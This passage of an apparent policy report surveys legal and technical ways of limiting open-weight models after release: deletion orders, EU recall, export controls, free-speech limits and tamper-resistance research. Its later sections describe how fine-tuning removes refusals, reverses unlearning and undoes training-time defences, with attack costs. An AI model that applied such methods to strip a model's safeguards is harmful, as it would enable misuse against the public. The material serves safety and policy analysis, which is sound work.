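The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, which it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The idea is that a company shouldn't benefit from data it had no right to use, and a model trained on the data is often worth more than the data itself.

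The FTC's December 2023 settlement with Rite Aid extended deletion to other companies. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged many customers. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

This worked, as far as anyone can tell, because the copies were in a small number of known places. Rite Aid knew which suppliers it had dealt with, but Z.ai has no list of the people who downloaded GLM-5.2. Also, a federal injunction binds only the defendant, its employees and agents, and people who knowingly act together with them. It does not bind someone who downloaded a model from a public page last year and has no connection with the developer. The FTC or a claimant would have to start a new case against that person and show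 that they had broken the law too.

### Recall under the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first talk to the provider and, if the model poses a systemic risk, accept binding commitments to reduce that risk.

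The power took effect on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of its use. The Act's duties for general-purpose models had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare certain technical documents or, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when developers use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Nor does it remove any model from Article 93.

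Oddly, the exemption gives lighter duties to developers who give up the legal right to object to misuse. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do not count a licence as free and open-source if it restricts use according to the number of users, so Llama's licence seems to fail the test while MIT and Apache pass.

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products, so it is unclear what a provider would have to do to recall an open-weight model. Recalling a system means "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, or taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the same definition applies to models, a provider might comply by deleting its own page for the model, asking other hosts to delete theirs and telling known users to stop using it. The Commission could fine a provider for not trying, but a fine for failing to delete copies from other people's computers would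 seem unreasonable.

Article 93 also doesn't cover most people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification is large. The suggested threshold is one third of the computation used to train the original. Gomes objects that the most dangerous changes are tiny, and cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undermine a model's safeguards.

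A rough calculation shows how far apart these two quantities are. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each fragment of text. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model the size of GLM-5.2, with 40 billion active parameters, on ten examples of 500 fragments each, and goes through them five times. That is 25,000 fragments in all:

6 × 40,000,000,000 × 25,000 = 6 × 10^15 operations

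If the original model took 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24, more than 500 million times what this change took. A threshold low enough to catch this change would also catch practically every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose.

The Commission has even less power over a person who runs a model at home. The Act exempts individuals from its duties for users when their activity is purely personal and non-professional. Companies that build products on a recalled model are easier to act against, since national authorities have separate powers over AI systems that present a risk.

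### Data-protection orders

Italy's data-protection authority used a more established law against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It first asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where that data was stored. The two companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to them. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

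The order applied to DeepSeek's hosted service, although news reports often called it a ban on DeepSeek. Ten days earlier, DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence. The order did not apply to Italians who ran R1 on their own machines or used it through another company, because they sent no data to DeepSeek, and downloading the model could solve the problem for anyone worried about where their data went.

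A regulator could try to act against the weights themselves. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It also said that an authority might order a developer to delete a model if the developer had used the data unlawfully.

The General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that has published personal data and must erase them to take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data about the request, but not to make sure that they comply. Like the AI Act, the regulation also exempts purely personal or household activity, so an authority could pursue a company that kept a copy of the deleted model for its business, but usually not someone who kept one for private use.

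### Making possession a crime

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess, adapt, supply or offer to supply an AI tool made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Different parts of the Act come into force at different times, so whether prosecutors can use the offence depends on when the possession took place.

This is one of the few rules outside national-security law aimed at copies in private hands. Prosecutors don't need to show that the defendant agreed to a licence, ran a business or had any connection with the developer. The rule applies whether or not the developer is known or has withdrawn the model. A person who downloaded such a model years ago has a reason to delete it, while the other laws here give private individuals little or no reason to do so.

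The offence covers only tools made or adapted for this purpose. It would cover an adapter trained to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce abuse images, but presumably not the general image generator itself, despite the abuse images in its training data. This narrow scope makes the law much easier to defend, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to own such an adapter. The government also provided for authorised testers to examine models, because a company that checked whether its own model could produce these images might otherwise commit an offence.

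Enforcement still depends on police finding the file. They may come across one when they search a suspect's computer for other reasons, but a small adapter with an uninformative name is easy to overlook. The new offence may have similar limits to the older offence of possessing abuse images, which continue to circulate even though British police arrest hundreds of people a month for online child sexual abuse offences, according to the National Crime Agency. The new offence will probably still make these models riskier to keep and share, and deter some people from looking for one.

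The same approach would be much harder to justify for a general-purpose model. Most people who downloaded GLM-5.2 have ordinary uses for it, and they got it with the developer's permission. A law against possessing it would make them offenders unless they heard about it and deleted their copies in time.

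## Export controls, bans on use and free speech

Governments usually control a dangerous technology through the companies that supply it, because those are much easier to find than everyone who has a copy. Export law does this for technology leaving a country. In the summer of 2026, American officials considered restricting models entering the country from China. Both approaches face problems because the files are already public and because American courts have treated some computer code as speech.

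### Why export law leaves published information alone

The US Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. A company needs a licence to send some of these to certain countries or customers. But the regulations don't apply to most "published" technology and software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. The separate regulations for weapons have a similar exclusion, and Lawfare points out that neither exclusion would normally cover a company's confidential test results.

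The reasons for this are practical and constitutional. An official considering a licence application asks who will receive the technology and what they will do with it, and a public web page has no particular recipient. Requiring a government licence to publish also looks a lot like censorship. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the weapons rules were unconstitutional insofar as they stopped private researchers from publishing their work on cryptography.

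The exclusion has limits. Since 2020 the regulations have covered certain gun-making files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, even after someone posts them online. Commerce could try to write a similar exception for weights, which are also files that people use rather than read, but it would have to survive a free speech challenge.

### The January 2025 rule

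Commerce first tried to control weights directly in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule was mostly about chips, but it also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold was about twice what the most advanced models of the time had used, and ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the controls left out closed models below the threshold and all open-weight models. Commerce reasoned that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

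In many cases an American company would have needed a licence to send a very large model privately to one foreign customer, but not to post the same files publicly for anyone in the world to download. This looks strange, but it makes more sense if the aim was to protect secrets. Controlling transfers can help keep a model secret, but is no use once everyone has it.

The exemption also gave some developers a reason to publish their weights. The rule covered weights that foreign companies produced on American-controlled chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that these companies could escape the controls by releasing their models openly.

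Even without the exemption, the threshold might have missed the Chinese models that later alarmed Washington. At six operations per active parameter for each fragment of text, Kimi K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold only after training on this many fragments:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 104,000,000,000) ≈ 160 trillion

Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. It may have used several times as many for K3, and later stages of training add to the total, but a tenfold increase seems unlikely.

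The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. Commerce never enforced it, but it remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. By then the administration had expressed support for open models. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, recalled that policymakers had been debating a ban a year earlier. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) interpreted his remarks as government opposition to export controls on open-weight models.

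*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage of supply that a few companies control. One fairly obvious candidate is the transfer of unpublished weights abroad, which a government can license like any other transfer of technology. Another is chip supply, since few companies can make the chips needed to train large models. A third is access to hosted models, which a developer can refuse to a rival that wants to distil them.

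After a model is published, governments have far fewer places to enforce export controls, mainly the companies that rent out hardware. To control downloads, a host would have to check every visitor's identity, which would end open access, and any approved visitor could still share the file. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* rejects such controls, and they seem unlikely to work on a model that has already been released.

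### The dispute over Chinese models in 2026

Kimi K3 reopened the argument in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Some officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The administration also weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models through distillation. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the government could impose sanctions for what he called theft.

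The specific accusation was that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts this because Fable 5 was so new. The dates give him some support. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only a little over three weeks in total when Bessent spoke, because of the June shutdown. But Moonshot could also have learned from older American models. Masnick also rejects the word "theft". He sees distillation as learning from another model's answers, and notes that American labs trained on whatever they could get, including, in Anthropic's case, pirated books.

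The American industry split roughly along commercial lines. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) noted that companies selling closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. According to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026), none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia had an interest in open models because it sells the chips that people use to run them. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and PPC Land put the total at 77 organisations.

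The signatories conceded the main point against them, that a developer can't control weights after release and that other people's modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. The Next Web likened their argument to Anthropic's complaint about the June directive, which was that other models had the same capability, so restricting Anthropic's own would take that capability only from people who follow the rules.

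Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic thinks a ban on business use would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. Amodei worried more that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not it published the weights.

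Amodei called instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted the letter's claim about defenders, because an attacker with a capable enough model might be able to weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years to build.

Compulsory testing could work as a ban on the most capable open-weight models. If a hosted model fails, its developer can add filters, but the developer of an open-weight model has to make the weights safe in themselves or withhold them. Masnick exaggerated this problem in a headline that accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. One writer in Tech Policy Press wants testing to work as a ban, arguing that reviews are ineffective unless the government bans the models that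 fail. Testing also depends on developers taking part, and Amodei accepted that it would have to be global and include China.

The actual federal review was much weaker. According to Compliance Week, a presidential order of 2 June directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing. In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the scheme exempted American companies' open-weight models. The White House did not plan to publish the details. Perhaps officials didn't want to slow down American open models when the leading ones were Chinese, but the exemption excludes the releases for which early access matters most.

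Hedlin (2026) complained in late September, in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, that what to do about open models had received surprisingly little attention. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in July that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The November rule that ended 4E091 mainly concerns chips and the overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule may delay a successor to Kimi K3, but it doesn't stop American companies from using the Kimi K3 files they already have.

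### Which users a ban would reach

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, has argued that a ban could be effective because it would bind companies and hosts, even though individuals could still run the files. Tech Policy Press quotes the journalist Tony Peng as arguing that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. Both seem to expect legitimate companies to comply, but they disagree about whether that would be enough to make a ban effective.

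Companies tend to obey such bans. A 2024 law set fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies that kept distributing TikTok under Chinese ownership, but it did not penalise users. When the law took effect in January 2025, TikTok stopped working for Americans and disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores. The service came back within a day, after Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law. In 2024 the Commerce Department also banned sales and updates of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, but told existing users they could keep it without penalty.

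A downloaded model, however, keeps working indefinitely without its maker's support. TikTok needs its maker's servers, and antivirus software gradually stops being useful without updates.

A ban on Chinese models would still affect most of the commercial market. A bank, for example, would switch to other models because its lawyers and auditors would insist. American cloud companies would stop offering the Chinese models, which would cut off customers without the hardware to run them. Hugging Face is an American company, so a ban on hosting could also remove the main download pages for people in every country, at least until others posted copies elsewhere.

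Derivatives would be harder to regulate. A business may not know that software it bought contains a fine-tuned version of a Chinese model such as Qwen. The government would have to decide how closely a model can be based on a Chinese one before the rules apply, and a supplier could probably hide a model's origins.

The ban would miss people who run a small model such as Qwen3.8-27B on a laptop, and anyone with a server who is willing to break the law. It would also miss users and hosts abroad, and some of those hosts might keep serving Americans. It would barely affect a foreign intelligence service, but it might deter a less committed attacker who uses whichever American service is easiest.

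Mollick's claim therefore holds up well if the aim is to keep Chinese models out of American businesses, whether to protect American suppliers or because officials fear the models have hidden flaws. It is much weaker if the aim is to prevent attacks. A ban could even hurt defenders, because security companies and university researchers are among those most likely to obey it. CrowdStrike, which sells cybersecurity software, signed the July letter.

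The effect of a restriction also depends on which legal tool the government uses. The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what people may export to a listed company, but not what Americans may receive from it. The department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and Americans were still downloading its models in 2026.

Treasury sanctions are broader, because they forbid Americans to deal in a sanctioned party's property. But the law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Published weights also may not be anyone's property. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Treasury could not sanction certain programs used by Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, because nobody could change, control or own them. Weights are harder to classify,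 since their publisher may hold a copyright. Congress could avoid some of these problems by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

### China's own debate

The US government can reduce American demand for Chinese models, but the Chinese government can cut off the supply of new ones. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Nine days later Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China must encourage open source.

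Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against treating that line from Xi as a decision, because his next point was about security and control. Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security, even when they conflict. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a compromise taking shape in which developers could release basic models freely, officials would review frontier models, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. They explain that Beijing has supported openness so far because it helps make up for a shortage of computing power and gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for.

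On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but doesn't cover foreigners' use of the model through a website or app. The US Commerce Department took almost the opposite approach in June, when it treated access to a hosted model as an export. Like American law, the draft excludes technology that is already public.

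The reach of China's draft export controls depends heavily on how officials interpret the categories. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that it would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model that is good at programming can do some of both. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit software, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. But the new rules would not apply to GLM-5.3's weights, because they were public before the draft appeared.

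The draft's effect on future releases is less clear. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need permission to publish weights that contain restricted technology. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The consultation closed on 15 November.

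In Raschka's benchmark comparison, the leading American open model in early December was 84 days further behind the proprietary models than Moonshot's was. If no Chinese company had released its weights, the best open model would have been about that much further behind. This rough estimate assumes that American developers would have done equally well without Chinese models to learn from or compete with, which is doubtful, so the true effect might be larger. Even so, stopping Chinese releases, one of the most drastic policies available to Beijing, might set open models back by only a few months.

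### Whether weights are speech

An American ban or licensing system would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts began applying it to computer code in the 1990s, when people needed a licence to export encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Lawfare recounts that the State Department refused permission to share the source code (the form of a program that people write and read) or a paper describing the algorithm. A district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. An appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. People still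 often cite the withdrawn opinion, though it does not bind any court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials let him export a printed book chapter containing code, but said he needed a licence to export an electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government might still be able to regulate code because of what it does, and sent the case back to the lower court.

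The government's side did better in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's magazine had published DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs. The appeals court agreed that code can be speech, but upheld an order against publishing DeCSS because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock films, not the ideas it conveyed. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, a test that allows a restriction if it serves a substantial public interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

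Weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers can learn how a program works by reading its code, but hardly anyone can learn much from reading billions of numbers, and no person chose those numbers individually. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law against transmitting dangerous weights would regulate what the weights do, since they generally express nothing. It adds that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

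Another essay in Lawfare argues nearly the opposite, that large language models have a good claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, so the government would have to show a compelling need and use the least restrictive means. Researchers could add that they learn from weights by running experiments on them, even if they can't read them directly.

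A Chinese company that publishes from Beijing has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive speech from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans reply to a notice before they could receive foreign communist propaganda by post. The Court upheld the TikTok law in 2025, but mainly because the app collected so much data about Americans. That reason would not apply to a model that runs offline and sends no data to its developer.

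How well a ban works would also matter in court. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show that a restriction would directly and materially reduce the harm it targets. If the government justified a ban by the danger of cyberattacks, it would have to explain how the ban would prevent attacks if mostly banks and universities obeyed it. A narrower rule against using foreign models in, say, power stations would be easier to defend.

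### Licensing publication

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Such a system would have a better chance of surviving if a court later decided that they were.

Courts worked out many of these protections in cases about film censorship. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a censor who wants to stop a film must decide quickly, go to court and prove the case there, and the court must rule promptly. Licensing officials also need definite standards, so that they can't refuse a license simply because they dislike what the applicant has to say. The appeals panel in Bernstein's case objected that the encryption rules lacked these safeguards.

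For weights, these principles might require a fixed deadline, published criteria and a judge who can examine the test results. Publishing the criteria would be the hardest part. The presidential order of June 2026 called for a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and a developer would struggle to challenge a failing grade on a test it could not see. But officials have good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a detailed public test of attack skills could help people acquire them.

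Mark and Scher classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, which American courts view with particular suspicion. Judges generally prefer to let people publish and hold them responsible afterwards, but punishing a developer after release would not retrieve the copies of the weights that others had already downloaded. In 1979 a federal judge accepted a similar argument about irreversible harm and ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to publish an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Six months later a newspaper printed much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

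## Limits trained into the weights

Since nobody can recall every copy of a published model, some developers try to limit what any copy can do before release. The limit has to hold even though users can edit all of the model's weights. Researchers have concentrated on two methods: keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, and training the model to resist later changes.

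### Why filters and refusals give way

Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 because every request passed through its servers. Developers sometimes publish similar filters with open-weight models, but people who run the model themselves can leave them out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says these filters still have some value because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give companies something to build into their products.

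Refusals are part of the weights, so a user can't leave them out. But training a model to refuse a question mostly changes its responses rather than its knowledge, and further training can reverse the change. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training cut the refusal rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reversed the unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples.

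### Leaving dangerous material out

It might be more effective never to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. They then tested the models on related but fairly harmless facts, as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

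The filter had two stages. The first searched for keywords such as "pathogen" and passed the more than 90% of documents that contained fewer than two. The rest went to a small language model trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with at least two keywords, which removed more than 8% of the total, including plenty of harmless biology.

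The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test. The team found no loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, but warned that removing so much data might have effects that standard tests don't detect.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 updates to the weights. The models still resisted substantially, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal response to harmful material, quickly failed the same test. This test matters for companies that adapt a model to their own work and don't want to remove its safeguards.

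Filtering was a much weaker safeguard when the prompt contained the missing information. The team produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

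O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a person who can find the right text gains little from the model, because they could read it themselves. This argument is reasonable for a small model answering questions about one abstract, but less reassuring for a model that can search for a hundred papers and explain to a novice how they fit together.

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. It has done little to stop models from producing toxic text, perhaps because being offensive doesn't require any special facts. The American disputes of 2026 were largely about cyberattacks, and Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering would help against them, since attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Removing everything useful for attacking software from the training data would probably make a model worse at programming.

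### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version as capable as possible at biology and another at cyberattacks, and released neither.

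They compared both with o3, a leading hosted model of the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The cyberattack version scored below o3 on the harder hacking challenges, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area.

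OpenAI was measuring what the released model could become, which is sensible before an irreversible release. But the result applies only to that model, and we can infer very little about the open-weight models of late 2026 from a comparison with o3. Wallace and colleagues also warned against judging each release only against existing open models, because a series of small improvements could reach a dangerous level without any one release looking like a big step.

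The experiment also had a discouraging result for filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It had not halved the biology data for its hosted model o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology after OpenAI trained both to stop refusing. This may be because a fact that appears in many documents will probably survive the loss of half of them. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document. Developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters for outsiders to tell which approach they took.

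### Filtering individual words

The strongest filtering result of 2026 came from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. For example, this kind of filter can remove a phrase about food poisoning from an article about growing vegetables indoors and keep the rest. The models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show truly dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a substitute for dangerous knowledge.

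Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computation an ordinary model, trained on unfiltered data, would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match their largest filtered model, an ordinary model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train it. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from medical exams. They did as well as ordinary models in the humanities and in most sciences, but slightly worse in biology. Filtering out dangerous virology would probably do some similar damage to a model's abilities in nearby areas of research.

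The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it is to undo the filter. Teaching a trained model something new takes much less computation than starting again. Rathi and Radford measured that difficulty separately by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until they caught up with an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. That is a real improvement, but larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, which is worrying because the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than those tested.

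A related method lets the developer keep the material in the training data, confine what the model learns about a dangerous subject to certain weights, and delete those weights before release. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a single training run can then yield both a complete model for the developer to host and a reduced one to publish. In that paper, the complete model was somewhat worse at biology than an ordinary model.

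Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much filtering achieves. They compared a filtered and an unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, rewriting the weights of one at a time in an equivalent form that left every answer unchanged. When they rewrote the filtered model, it matched the unfiltered one in a short retraining run, on the questions used for training. When they rewrote the unfiltered model instead, it learned more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

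That claim goes further than their results. On questions outside the training set, rewriting the filtered model only narrowed its deficit from about 15 points to 6. They also ran only 293 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in the original experiment. Still, they showed that a model without the dangerous data can learn it quickly, so a developer can't infer from the filter alone that the model will resist learning it.

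### Training a model to resist changes

The second method rehearses the attack during training. PATCHER, a procedure from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), alternates between two stages. First it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples and records how far each weight moves. Then it adjusts the original model to reduce this quantity:

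loss = α × L(*w* + *d*) + (1 − α) × L(*w*)

Here *w* is the model's weights, *d* is the change the simulated attack made, and L is low when the model is likely to give safe answers. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacked version counts. Training therefore favours weights that behave safely both before and after the attack. Earlier methods simulated a new attack for every adjustment, so long attacks took too much computation. PATCHER reuses each attack for many adjustments.

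The main test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After an attack with one set of harmful examples, the PATCHER model complied with 18% of harmful requests on a standard benchmark, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. With a different set of harmful examples, the figures were 71% and 76%, so the protection depended heavily on the attack. An earlier method called TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in both cases. The researchers report that PATCHER preserved the model's usefulness. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison partly because others had found that it damaged fluency and unrelated abilities.

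Independent tests are usually harsher than a developer's own. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with many settings for each. Five models had special defences, though PATCHER came out too late to be included. The study scored answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model's worst result was above 0.74.

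Defences against retraining may face a deeper obstacle. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat resistance as the number of extra steps that retraining takes. They built a defence that greatly slows retraining without changing the model's answers. They then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo it, along with a broad class of similar defences, with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. They still consider such defences useful against accidental misuse. Casper and colleagues make the more general point that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

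### A durable limit as a cost

A durable limit, then, is one that makes the forbidden ability expensive to restore. Counting training steps is a poor way to measure the expense, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run 10,000. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two chips. If each chip costs $4 an hour to rent, that is:

17 × 2 × $4 = $136

Good data may be very expensive. The dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues relied on had cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The expense could stop a lone amateur, but a government could easily afford it.

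The cost also has a ceiling, because nobody needs to restore an ability that they can get more cheaply elsewhere:

effective barrier = the lower of the cost of restoring the ability and the cost of getting it another way

Other ways around a limit might include training a new model or distilling a hosted one, but the cheapest is usually to download a comparable model without the limit. One careful developer therefore achieves little if its competitors publish equally capable models without similar limits. Limits on new models also don't affect models that are already public.

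Finally, only one person has to pay to restore an ability. If that person spends $200,000 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost averages $20 per person, and the downloaders don't need the expertise to do the work themselves. Takedowns are more useful against the altered copy than against the original model, because anyone who can't find the altered copy has to redo the work.

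## How trusted platform modules and remote attestation work

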